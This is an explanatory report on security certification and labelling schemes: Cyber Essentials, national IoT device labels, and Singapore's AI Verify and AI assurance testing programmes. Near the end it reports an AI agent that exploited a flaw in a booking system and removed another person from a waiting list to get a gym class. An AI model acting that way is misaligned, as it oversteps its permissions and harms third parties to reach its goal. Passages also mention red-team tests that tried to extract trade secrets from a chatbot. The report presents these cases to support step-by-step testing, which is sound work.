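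In November 2026, DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) announced a 75% discount for small and medium-sized firms, cutting the price of the basic certificate to between £80 and £125 plus VAT. Businesses that have signed the pledge can also refer groups of their suppliers for free certification. If these businesses chose the first groups by lot, the government could learn whether certification reduces incidents at little extra cost.

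### Evidence on the controls themselves

Two technical studies by the computer scientist Jose Such and colleagues, summarised by Pye Tait, support the choice of controls. In 2015, the researchers analysed 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet and found that the controls dealt with 99% of them. In 2019, they examined 137 vulnerabilities that each affected at least one of 20 small and medium-sized firms. The controls dealt fully with 69%, partly with 29% and not at all with 1.5%.

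These studies show what the controls can do when a firm applies them properly, but not how many certified firms do so. That uncertainty matters most at the basic level, where nobody tests the systems. The scheme also isn't meant to stop advanced attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

Recent incidents suggest that basic weaknesses still matter. *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses* (Hinton, 2026) cites NCSC figures showing that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: flaws in public-facing applications, deceptive messages, misused accounts or exposed remote-access services. The scheme's five controls address much of this, but they can only limit the damage when an employee falls for a deceptive message.

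The most relevant field evidence comes from St. James's Place, a large British financial company that required more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus, which involves hands-on tests. Security incidents then fell by 80%, according to *The reality of cyber risk* by IASME, which runs the scheme. Because the certificate was compulsory, self-selection is much less of a problem here than in the insurance data. But IASME gives no dates, incident counts or comparison group. Incidents might have fallen anyway, especially if the company acted after an unusually bad period.

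### Success or failure

Supporters can point to the scheme's steady growth and loyal members. The number of basic certificates rose by about 20% in the year to June 2026, and the scheme now reaches a substantial share of large and medium-sized employers. The scheme also costs the government little to run because applicants pay the fees.

The scheme may also have helped organisations that never applied. Pye Tait found that 13% of those without a certificate had used the scheme's published guidance. Cyber Essentials also checks basics that a broader standard can miss. Among 53 organisations that held ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the scheme's five controls.

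Critics point to the scheme's low uptake. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* noted in October 2024 that about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate. Joseph Jarnecki of the defence think tank RUSI told the outlet that with so few members it was hard to know whether the scheme was good value for money. He thought the government had relied too heavily on incentives and been too cautious about regulation, but he doubted that making the certificate compulsory for everyone would be worth the cost of enforcement.

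The critics have the better case if the scheme was meant to set a minimum standard for the whole economy. The smallest firms often have no IT staff and could gain most from a short list of instructions, but they are the least likely to join. Even if the number of certificates keeps growing by 20% a year, it will take about six years to equal a tenth of the number of businesses with employees. The scheme has done better as a check on suppliers, because large customers can make a certificate worth having even for a firm that sees no other benefit.

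## Security labels for connected devices, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019 several governments have introduced security labels for the consumer Internet of Things (IoT), meaning everyday devices that connect to the internet, such as cameras, routers, door locks and baby monitors. The labels are meant to help household buyers, who can't demand certification from a webcam maker the way a bank can insist that its suppliers hold Cyber Essentials.

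Governments took up the problem partly because of Mirai, malicious software that spread through cameras, video recorders and routers in 2016. Mirai broke into devices by trying a short list of factory-set usernames and passwords. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* that it controlled about 600,000 devices at its peak. Criminals used them to flood websites and internet services with traffic. In October 2016 one such attack hit Dyn, a company that directs browsers to the right servers, and many Americans could not reach sites such as Twitter and Netflix.

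Insecure devices cause two problems. The first is that buyers can't see how secure a device is, which is Akerlof's lemons problem, and a label can help with that. The second is that an insecure device can harm people other than its owner. An infected camera usually keeps working, so its owner may never notice that criminals are using it to attack others. Buyers may pay more to keep strangers from watching their children through a camera, but they have much less reason to pay to protect somebody else's website, even if a label gives them perfect information.

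### The baseline standard

Most of the national labels draw on the European standard EN 303 645. It began as a code of practice with 13 guidelines, which the British government published in 2018. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2019 and a full standard in 2020.

Three of its provisions matter most. Devices must not share a default password, so a router shipped with the password "admin" fails, while one with a random password printed on its base can pass. The maker must give people a way to report security flaws. It must also keep the software updated and tell buyers for how long.

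Other provisions cover the design of the device, which should encrypt its communications, store keys and other secrets securely, and switch off connections it does not need. It should also check that its software is genuine, cope with power cuts and reject badly formed input. Users should be able to set it up safely and delete their data easily. Some of these provisions are requirements and the rest are recommendations.

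The standard would have stopped Mirai's main method of attack. But most of its provisions concern features and procedures, and a product can meet them all and still contain a serious programming error. The standard also does not specify who should check a product, and the national labels differ most on this point.

### Singapore's four levels

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in October 2020. The label has four levels, shown by one to four asterisks. Makers declare their own compliance for the first two levels, and approved laboratories test products for the other two, a CSA official told Cybersecurity Magazine.

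| Level | What it adds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No universal default password, software updates, a way to report flaws | Maker's declaration |
| 2 | Secure communications, secure storage of sensitive data, stronger authentication | Maker's declaration |
| 3 | Secure development practices and an automated scan of the software | Declaration and laboratory test |
| 4 | Penetration testing, in which testers try to break in | Declaration and laboratory tests |

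At launch, CSA's Level 2 covered secure development, such as whether the maker had analysed likely threats, according to IoT Australia's *Singapore launches security labelling for consumer IoT devices* (2020). CSA has since moved these requirements to Level 3, so a Level 2 label from 2021 is not directly comparable with one from 2026.

The laboratory tests are modest compared with a Common Criteria evaluation of a smart card. At Level 3, automated tools search the device's software for known critical weaknesses and malware. According to *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers*, by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), the penetration test at Level 4 provides "a basic level of resistance against common cybersecurity attacks". CSA specifies how to assess each provision, and laboratories need accreditation and competent staff, so different laboratories should reach similar results.

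Applying for a Singapore label is cheap. The government charges S$142 for Level 2, according to GoBusiness' *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT (Level 2)*, and S$633 for Level 3. Makers at the upper levels must also pay for the laboratory's work. A label lasts up to three years.

The lower levels come close to Spence's case of a mark that both good and bad sellers can obtain, except that a careless maker must either improve its product or make a false statement to a government agency. Applicants also send supporting evidence, but nobody independently tests whether the device matches it.

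### Voluntary labels and compulsory routers

*Security in the Billions*, a study by Mitchell, Rowley and colleagues for the Atlantic Council think tank, reports that CSA had issued 176 labels by July 2022, triple the number at the start of that year. It lists 148 (84%) at Level 1, 16 at Level 2, none at Level 3 and 10 at Level 4, which leaves two unaccounted for.

Much of this growth was compulsory. Every home router sold in Singapore must meet Level 1, and routers accounted for more than half of the labels. Fewer than 88 labels therefore went to products whose makers could choose whether to apply. If these makers resembled the group as a whole, most of them chose the easiest option.

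By mid-February 2026, 870 products had obtained the label, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026). That is almost five times the figure for July 2022. The share of products with the label can't be calculated, because nobody has published a reliable number of connected products on sale in Singapore.

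The official figures are also hard to reconcile. In February 2026 the *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* list from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) had 516 entries. The gap between this and the ministry's count may reflect expired labels or entries that cover several models. By late November CSA's *CLS Full Product List*, which includes archived products, had 897 entries. If this list counts products the same way as the ministry, the scheme added only 27 in nine months. That seems unlikely, because CSA issued at least ten labels in two days that February.

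CSA lists each product's level, but there appears to be no published total by level. The newest entries suggest makers now often go beyond Level 1. Of the ten most recent in February, nine were ASUS routers at Level 2 and one was a TP-Link router at Level 1. The two newest in November were TP-Link products at Level 4, including a router for the telecoms company Singtel. These samples are tiny, cover only a few days and consist mostly of routers, so they can't show what share of all labels is above Level 1.

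Makers also have a new reason to seek higher-level labels, because the government plans to make Level 2 compulsory for home routers by the end of 2027. ASUS obtained its nine labels less than three weeks before the ministry published this plan. It may have been preparing for the rule, or may have wanted the better label anyway.

Level 1 is therefore a condition of sale for routers and no longer a voluntary mark. Only a higher level can help buyers choose between models. If secure and insecure routers all hold Level 1, the two shares in Edelman's condition are equal, and seeing the label does not change the chance that a router is secure.

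### Whether infections have fallen

According to the official interviewed by Cybersecurity Magazine, CSA judges the scheme's success by how many products carry the label, whether makers move to higher levels, what the public says about the label in an annual survey and how many devices in Singapore are infected. An international operation against a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, found about 2,700 such devices in Singapore.

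That number alone is weak evidence about the label. Some of the infected devices may have been years older than the scheme, and the official did not say how many had labels. The total also depends on which botnets the police investigate. A more useful comparison would be infections per thousand routers at each level, with older models counted separately. CSA knows each product's level, and internet providers often know which routers their customers use, so such a study looks feasible.

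The ministry considers the Level 1 requirements insufficient against attacks that exploit weak encryption, authentication or storage. In 2022, Mitchell and colleagues suggested that Singapore gradually require Level 2. They pointed out that the change would be easy to administer because Levels 1 and 2 both relied on self-declaration. That reliance also means the new rule will require more of makers without adding an independent test.

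Mitchell and colleagues also asked CSA to review the scheme and publish the results, including whether shoppers had changed what they bought and whether fewer insecure devices were on sale. Both questions still matter, and the growth in labels does not show whether either change has happened.

### Finland, Germany and Japan

Finland introduced its label in November 2019, almost a year before Singapore. It started with three products, including a fitness watch from Polar. The Finnish label has a single level and requires independent testing. Germany's label, launched around the start of 2022, also has a single level but is based on the maker's declaration. The German security agency, BSI, checks whether the application is plausible and can inspect products later.

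Japan's scheme, JC-STAR, opened in March 2025 and resembles Singapore's. It has four levels, with self-declaration at the lower two and independent assessment at the upper two. All three schemes are voluntary for ordinary consumer products.

A company selling in all these countries would have to apply several times for one product. Mutual recognition reduces this work because each country accepts the other's label as evidence for its own. According to UL Solutions' *Singapore Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme CLS Certification*, Finland's label matches Singapore's Level 3 and above, while Germany's matches Level 2 and above. The difference reflects who checked the product, since Level 3 is the first level that requires a laboratory to do so.

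Singapore has similar arrangements with South Korea, Britain and Japan. The arrangement with Japan took effect on 1 June 2026 and covers products such as alarm systems and smart home hubs, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Japan launch mutual recognition of IoT cybersecurity labels*. South Korea's scheme has three levels, all of which require laboratory testing. Its middle level counts as Singapore's Level 3.

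Mutual recognition can raise the reward for a label, because one application opens several markets. But a country that accepts a foreign label depends on the foreign scheme's rigour. A maker could seek the most lenient assessor among the partner countries, as a company can shop for a lenient SOC 2 auditor. Singapore tries to limit this by matching levels, so that a label based on self-declaration does not count as proof of laboratory testing.

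Agreements between pairs of countries also become unmanageable as the number of schemes grows. Linking every pair takes 10 agreements for five countries and 55 for eleven. The CSA official called such arrangements a short-term solution. Singapore has therefore promoted ISO/IEC 27404, an international standard that describes what a labelling scheme should contain and how to compare the requirements of different schemes.

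Eleven countries and the European Commission cooperate in the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative, which held its fifth conference on 4 November 2026. Its members intend to set up a forum for multilateral cooperation, according to the European Commission's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative (GCLI)* (2026). They include Finland, Germany, Japan, Singapore, Britain and Australia, which announced its own device label in 2026. The Commission does not list the United States as a member.

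### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The American label has produced few results since the Biden administration presented the plan in July 2023. In March 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications and radio devices, voted unanimously to create the label, called the US Cyber Trust Mark.

The rules cover wireless consumer products and the apps and cloud services they need, but exclude cars, medical devices and industrial equipment. A qualifying product would carry a shield logo and a QR code, which buyers could scan to learn how to set the product up safely and how long the maker will support it. Unlike in Singapore, every product would go through laboratory tests, and there would be only one level.

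The FCC intends to leave the day-to-day running of the scheme to private companies called cybersecurity label administrators, which will decide on applications. One of them, the lead administrator, will also recommend the standards and tests. In December 2024 the FCC conditionally approved 11 administrators and chose UL Solutions, a large American product-testing company, to lead them. On 7 January, two weeks before President Biden left office, the White House (2025) announced the label's launch.

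Under its new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC then investigated UL's ties to China. An internal document quoted in Fox News' *Trump's FCC probes Biden admin Cyber Trust Mark initiative* cited UL's joint venture with a Chinese inspection company and its 18 testing locations in China. It also included the objection that Chinese products could get the label as easily as American ones.

Anne Neuberger, who had worked on the scheme as a White House official, defended UL. She said it had laboratories around the world and the FCC could require it to test outside China. That would have addressed the testing sites but not the joint venture.

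UL withdrew as lead administrator on 19 December 2025. In its letter, UL said it had delivered many of the foundations of the role and did not mention China, according to Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026). *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, by the law firm Wiley, attributes the withdrawal partly to Carr's concerns. Another administrator, CTIA Certification, had left in August 2025, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces 20-Business Day Filing Window* (2026).

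The FCC appointed the ioXt Alliance, a non-profit American certification body, as the new lead administrator on 13 April 2026 (Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026)). In August it conditionally approved two more administrators, IIA Lab Services and Element Materials Technology.

More than three years after the announcement, no product carries the mark. Conditional approval does not allow an administrator to authorise the label, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026). An administrator must first sign a trademark agreement and obtain accreditation for the scheme. It cannot be accredited until the FCC has set up the accreditation programme, and the FCC was still working out the security requirements and tests in late October 2026.

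Work on the scheme has resumed. On 27 October the FCC asked for comments on several unsettled details, and Carr put Commissioner Olivia Trusty in charge. She hopes labelled products will reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*). *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark* (Collins, 2026) gives the FCC's forecast as late 2027.

The FCC has not yet decided how long a certificate should last. A committee of companies and other interested parties recommended five years, because more frequent renewals would burden makers. FCC staff prefer three, arguing that threats change too fast for a longer period (*FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026)). At renewal, a product would have to meet any requirements added since its last certificate. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks on baby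 monitors, home cameras and products for children.

The mark's usefulness will depend just as much on oversight between renewals. *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026) reports that the FCC is asking how administrators should monitor products already on sale, handle complaints and deal with products that no longer comply. TRUSTe's missed reviews show why it matters who does this work and who checks that it is done.

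Applicants will probably pay for their own assessments, because the FCC gives the administrators no money and expects them to share the lead administrator's costs. The ioXt Alliance has moved to paid membership and lists certification under the Cyber Trust Mark among the benefits. This is the issuer-pays model again, although the FCC can end the authority of an administrator that fails to maintain its competence or accreditation.

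Makers also have legal reasons for caution. Wiley notes that the FCC refused to give holders of the mark a safe harbour, meaning legal protection if a certified product is hacked. A company that displays the mark is making a public claim about security, which a plaintiff could later quote in court. That risk may deter careless makers, which would make the mark more reliable, but it could also discourage careful makers if their lawyers are cautious.

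The government could offer a stronger reward through its own purchases. A June 2025 executive order directed officials to change the procurement rules so that, by 4 January 2027, consumer IoT products sold to federal agencies would have to carry the mark. On the FCC's current timetable, no product will be certified by that date.

### Whether shoppers pay for security

Supporters of the American label say that shoppers will reward it. Grace Burkard, ioXt's director of operations, told Collins that Americans are willing to pay more for products with stronger protections. Her organisation will run the scheme, but several experiments suggest the same.

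Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, ran an experiment with 3,000 people in Britain. Participants repeatedly chose between versions of a connected device that differed in price, functions and security label. The researchers used these choices to work out how much participants valued each feature. People were more likely to choose a device with a label, whichever of three designs they saw. For two of the designs, they would pay as much for security as for better functions.

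In *Security Update Labels*, a German team (Morgner, Mai and colleagues, 2020) used a similar method to test labels that show how long the maker guarantees security updates. More than 1,400 people took part. The length of the guarantee accounted for 8% to 35% of the influence on their choices. It mattered most for products they saw as risky, where it was twice as important as other leading features. How quickly the maker promised to fix a new flaw accounted for another 7% to 25%.

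These percentages measure importance relative to the other features in the experiment, so they do not mean that sales would rise by 35%. Participants in both studies also spent no money, and people often state a higher price than they would really pay.

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) compared hypothetical and real payments in 28 studies of many kinds of goods. The median hypothetical value was 1.35 times the real one, though the gap was far larger in some studies. At the median ratio, someone who says they would pay $27 extra for a secure camera would pay about $20. The estimates are therefore still useful if they are lowered to allow for this bias.

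A smaller American experiment, *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, 2023), addressed this problem by giving 180 people a financial reason to state their true valuations. Participants were still willing to pay significantly more for devices with better practices. The largest premium was for storing data in a form that did not identify the user. Participants valued multi-factor authentication least, mainly because they found it inconvenient, although it protects accounts well.

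That last result is awkward for security labels, because buyers and attackers may care about different features. A mark that bundles many requirements partly avoids this problem, since buyers can't reject the inconvenient ones separately. But its value to them then depends on whether they trust the whole bundle.

All three experiments also showed participants the information directly. In a shop, a small shield appears alongside the price, the brand and customer reviews, and many buyers will never look at it. Suppose a label is worth $20 to shoppers who notice it, but only one in ten does, so it is worth about $2 per device on average. If testing and paperwork cost the maker $30,000, it needs to sell 15,000 devices to break even. A large brand can easily sell that many, but a small company with a niche product may not.

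An online shop could measure the security label's effect on real purchases with a randomised trial, like those of web seals, that shows the label to only some visitors. Singapore would suit such a trial because hundreds of labelled products are already on sale there. Until someone runs one, the best estimate is that some shoppers value security and that the label affects sales less than the surveys imply.

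### Britain's minimum requirements

In 2019 the British government consulted on several options, including a rule that shops could sell only connected devices with a security label. It instead chose minimum security requirements for the products themselves, which came into force on 29 April 2024 under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act.

The law covers the three main provisions of EN 303 645. Makers may not use universal or easily guessed default passwords, must publish a contact for reporting flaws, and must state the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. The law does not set the length of that period, so a maker can comply by promising a short one, as long as it tells buyers.

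Each product must come with a statement of compliance from the maker. This is still self-declaration, but with penalties of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. Regulators can also take bad products off the market, so the law meets two of Carnahan and Phelps's conditions for relying on self-declaration. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that the requirements also closely match Singapore's Level 1. The main difference is that Britain applies them to cameras, toys and televisions as well as routers.

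### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further, requiring makers to design products securely, handle flaws throughout a support period and keep technical records that regulators can inspect. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting (European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026)). The main requirements apply from December 2027.

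Most makers will assess their own products. Routers, smart locks, security cameras and baby monitors belong to a stricter category, and their makers will need an outside assessor unless they fully apply the relevant European standards. Products that comply will carry the CE mark, which is already compulsory for many goods in Europe.

The CE mark therefore won't help shoppers choose between two cameras, since both must have it. The law removes the worst products from sale. This also deals with the problem that labels could not solve, because a camera secure enough to stay out of a botnet protects strangers even if its buyer doesn't care about them.

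### Replaced by law or a preparation for it

On one reading of this history, voluntary labels failed and governments replaced them. In Singapore, most of the early labels were required by law, and 84% were at the lowest level. Britain moved to legal requirements without first trying a label for shoppers. The United States has spent more than three years on a label that no product carries. Nobody has shown that a national label raised sales or reduced infections.

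The other reading is that labels made later regulation easier. Singapore is the best evidence for this. When the government wanted secure routers, it already had a list of requirements, an application process and a public register, so it could make an existing level compulsory. It is now making Level 2 compulsory too. Makers of other products can see which level they may have to meet. Mitchell and colleagues proposed IP cameras, connected toys and smart locks as the next candidates for a compulsory Level 1.

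This reading is less convincing outside Singapore. The British code of practice came out before any of the national labels, and EN 303 645 grew from it, so Britain could write its law without first learning from a label. Laboratories gained experience from Finland's scheme and the upper levels of the Asian schemes, but British law does not require a laboratory test, and most products under the European law will not need one either.

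The standard seems to have mattered more than the labels. Once governments had agreed on a short list of sensible requirements, they could use it as the basis for a label, a condition of sale or both. The labels gave some makers an early reason to meet those requirements, although it is impossible to say how many would have done so anyway.

Labels may still help careful makers show that their products exceed the legal minimum. That requires laboratory testing, which costs more, so makers need a larger reward. In July 2022, the latest month for which Singapore's figures by level are available, ten products had undergone such testing.

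## Singapore's AI Verify and South Korea's AI trust certifications, 2020 to 2026

In May 2022 Singapore launched AI Verify, a framework for testing AI systems that comes with free software. A company that completes an AI Verify assessment gets only a report, whereas a device maker can earn up to four asterisks on the security labels that Singapore introduced for connected devices about a year and a half before AI Verify. South Korean organisations have awarded certificates for AI products since July 2020.

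### Eleven principles and 106 checks

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, developed AI Verify with the country's Personal Data Protection Commission. Their framework has 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and inclusive growth and well-being.

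Under each principle, the framework sets out the outcomes a company should aim for, the steps that lead to them (called process checks) and the evidence that would confirm each step. For each check, the user answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add an explanation. The AI Verify Foundation's web page for the *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 106 checks, including 17 on safety, 15 on transparency and one on explainability.

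Many of the checks concern paperwork. The checklist, *AI Verify Testing Framework*, includes a check on whether a company has told the relevant people that its product uses AI, and correspondence counts as evidence. Another check is whether the company has an in-house policy on communicating with consumers. In this respect AI Verify resembles a management-system standard, because a company with excellent policies can satisfy these checks even if its model is poor.

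Other checks involve measurements, but the company decides what counts as a good result. In one, the company runs its model several times on the same input and checks that the outputs stay within limits the system's owner accepts. Two companies could therefore get identical results and answer the check differently.

The software also runs technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), the toolkit could then test models that sort cases into categories or predict a number, but not generative AI.

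### An example assessment

Suppose a bank wants to test a model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay. As the AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* explains, the bank first decides what its report will contain. It can choose the charts page by page or use a standard template. The software then identifies the tests and checks the report requires.

The bank then supplies the model and a dataset, such as records of past applicants. The toolkit accepts tables and images, according to the AI Verify Foundation. It tests the model as a black box, comparing inputs with outputs without examining the model's inner workings.

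The fairness test might find that, among applicants who would have repaid, the model rejects 8% of men and 12% of women. The explainability test might show that income influences the predictions most. To test robustness, the software alters the data slightly and measures how well the model still performs.

Finally, the bank's staff answer the process checks and the software generates the report. In CDOTrends' *Singapore Doubles Down on Responsible AI*, Helen Wang, who validates AI models at the bank UBS, said the technical report includes definitions and explanations alongside the results.

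A customer who receives this report can see the four-point gap between men and women, which is more information than privacy seals provided. But the customer can't learn from the report whether that gap is acceptable. The results also depend on the data the bank chose. If the bank tested the model only on applicants with long credit histories, the results may not hold for young people or recent immigrants. If the bank designed its own report, it may have left out tests that a standard template would have included.

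### Why there is no pass mark

AI Verify's primer states that the toolkit "does not define ethical standards" and that there is no pass or fail. The Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) makes the same point and adds that a test does not guarantee that a system is completely safe or free from risks or biases.

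The toolkit's user generates a report, which is meant to let developers demonstrate their own claims about how their systems perform. The Future of Privacy Forum's primer, *AI Verify*, explains this aim and does not mention a certificate. When a company tests its own system, the report is a self-declaration with numerical results. Outside auditors can use the same checklist and software, which would make the report more credible, so a customer needs to know who carried out the assessment as well as what it found.

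This design was defensible in 2022. Acceptable error rates are very different for film recommendations and medical diagnoses, and there was little agreement on either. A single pass mark would have been arbitrary, and buyers might have trusted it too much. The government called AI governance testing "nascent" and planned to work with companies on industry benchmarks after the pilot.

However, the buyers who most need help are the least able to interpret the results. A large bank can ask its own specialists whether a four-point gap matters, but a small clinic probably cannot. Edelman's condition is also a problem, because careful and careless companies can both download the software and produce a report. Buyers therefore learn almost nothing about a company from the fact that it has one. They can tell the two kinds of company apart only by reading the report's contents, and only if the company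 did not choose the most flattering data.

AI Verify has no pass mark, so it cannot refuse anyone and has no rejection rate to report. TRUSTe reported that 12% of applicants failed to earn its seal, which at least gave outsiders a figure to question.

### Interest, membership and actual tests

Official announcements about AI Verify give several participation figures that are easy to confuse. When Singapore launched the pilot, ten companies, including Google, Meta and DBS Bank, had "tested and/or provided feedback", so it is unclear how many of them had tested a system.

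In June 2023 the government released the software's code and set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, to develop it further. The official release, reproduced in Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), reports that more than 50 companies had shown interest in AI Verify. It also announced more than 50 general members of the foundation, such as Adobe and Singapore Airlines, though a company can join without testing anything.

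Later figures, from programmes that the foundation and IMDA ran for generative AI, count applications that outside firms tested.

| Date | Official figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 10 companies | Tested AI Verify, gave feedback or both |
| June 2023 | More than 50 companies | Showed interest in AI Verify |
| June 2023 | More than 50 companies | Joined the foundation as general members |
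| May 2025 | 17 applications | Went through outside testing in the pilot |
| May 2026 | 30 applications | Went through outside testing with the sandbox's support |
| October 2026 | 5 firms | Gained accreditation as testers |

None of these figures is a count of completed AI Verify assessments. The foundation may not know how many have been completed, because anyone can download the toolkit and use it privately.

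### Tests for generative AI

The original toolkit became less useful as companies adopted chatbots and other products based on large language models (LLMs). The toolkit can compare a loan model's yes or no with the right answer, but a chatbot can answer one question correctly in thousands of ways.

The foundation launched a separate tool, Project Moonshot, in May 2024. It tests LLM applications with standard sets of questions and with attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a true-or-false question that wrongly describes nasi lemak, a local coconut rice dish. An application that accepts the description may be unreliable on other facts about Singapore.

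A year later, the foundation added generative AI to the main framework. IMDA also wrote a starter kit of voluntary guidelines for testing LLM applications. It covers five risks: inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to manipulative prompts. Under the guidelines, users should report their results with confidence intervals, which show how much a score might change with a different sample of questions.

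### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025 the foundation and IMDA began the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which was stricter than AI Verify because it required someone other than an application's builder or user to test the application. The pilot paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms, and about half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore. The applications had to be in use or intended for use. The testers examined the whole application as well as the language model inside it, because errors can also come from the documents and software around the model.

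The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the tests differed. Changi Airport's chatbot answers travellers' questions, so one of its testers, Guardrails AI, simulated many realistic conversations. One measure was the share of refusals where the chatbot should have been able to answer. At a manufacturer, the testing firm Vulcan tried to make an internal chatbot reveal trade secrets. At Changi General Hospital, Softserve used past records to test software that summarises medical reports.

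For an application that screens job candidates, the main concern was bias, and the tester calculated impact ratios. An impact ratio is the share of one group that the software selects, divided by the share of the group it selects most often:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / highest selection rate of any group

If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. A ratio of 1 means the software selects both groups equally often. As with AI Verify, someone still has to decide how low the ratio can be before the employer should stop using the software.

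The pilot's most important finding for certification was that standard tests rarely suited the applications being tested. Testers seldom used ready-made question sets, except to check for offensive or harmful content in applications open to the public, and mostly wrote or collected test data for each application. This probably made the results more useful to the organisation, but it also made them hard to compare. A hospital's score on its own records and an airport's score on its own simulated conversations measure different things, so a common mark would need different requirements for each kind of use.

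Judging the answers was also difficult. Human reviewers and language models each served as judges in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases. Participants warned that language models are fast and cheap judges but can be wrong, so people must check a sample of their decisions. In a certification scheme, an applicant could fail because the judge made a mistake, or pass because the judge had the same weaknesses as the applicant's system.

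The pilot did not show whether the applications were any good. Each organisation decided which risks mattered most to it, and the foundation and IMDA did not ask to see the test results. Not having to share results probably made it easier to recruit participants, since a regulator would have no record of bad ones. The published case studies are therefore a guide to testing methods, and a product's inclusion does not mean it was approved.

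### The sandbox

The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. By May 2026, it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 countries or territories, according to the foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total apparently includes the pilot's 17 applications, since the latest group had 13.

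The newer applications include a legal research tool, an accounting program and a chatbot that gives children emotional support. Changi General Hospital, the technology company NCS and the software company Fourtitude took part in both the pilot and the latest group. Their return suggests they found outside testing worthwhile, although three organisations are a small sample.

The sandbox offers participants modest rewards. The foundation introduces organisations to testers for free. Testers may charge fees, and the foundation has been working on a subsidy to cover part of them. Singapore's regulators can observe the tests unless the participant refuses. Even when they observe, they are not expected to confirm that an application meets their rules, so a company cannot use the sandbox to settle a legal question.

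### Accreditation for the testers

Companies looking for an outside tester had no good way to tell which firms were competent. Singapore's economic development agency (EDB, 2026) reports that the foundation saw no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm. This is another lemons problem, this time in the market for testers, because a firm that spends weeks on an assessment has to compete with one that runs a few standard questions and writes a confident report.

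Singapore announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026 and launched it on 14 October. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that five firms qualified in the first round: Resaro, Vulcan, AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering and the Singapore arm of PwC. All five had been testers in the 2025 pilot.

The foundation checks whether a firm can deliver the tests it claims to offer, using guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit. It also looks at the firm's finances, track record, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), accreditation covers particular kinds of testing, so a firm may be qualified to test one type of AI system and not another. Accreditation lasts a year.

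A company that hires one of these firms does not get a certificate for its application. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a system is completely safe. An assessment covers only the agreed risks at the time of the test, not later updates. A chatbot's owner could still advertise that an "accredited tester" had examined it, and customers might mistake this for official approval.

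The programme charges no fees, so the foundation does not lose income when it turns a firm down, but other conflicts of interest remain. The foundation wants to build a market for AI testing, which gives it a reason to accredit enough firms to serve that market. It also accredited Resaro, one of its premier members along with companies such as Google and Microsoft. Nothing suggests that Resaro got special treatment, but an independent accreditation body would avoid the question. The company under test still chooses the tester and usually pays it.

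Six firms had shown interest in accreditation by May, and all except Asenion were in the first group. Asenion may not have applied or may still be under review, so its absence does not show that it was refused.

In April 2026 Singapore also proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for testing generative AI with question sets and deliberate attacks, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). A standard for methods would make it easier to compare two testers' work, but would not by itself set a threshold for acceptable results.

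### Tests for AI agents

On the day it launched the accreditation programme, Singapore also released a starter kit for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent that had to book a gym class in Australia. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list.

A test of only the final result might have passed this agent, because its goal was to book the class. The kit therefore recommends examining each step, including which tools the agent used, what data it read and whether it stayed within its permissions. More than 20 companies that use or test AI helped to develop the kit.

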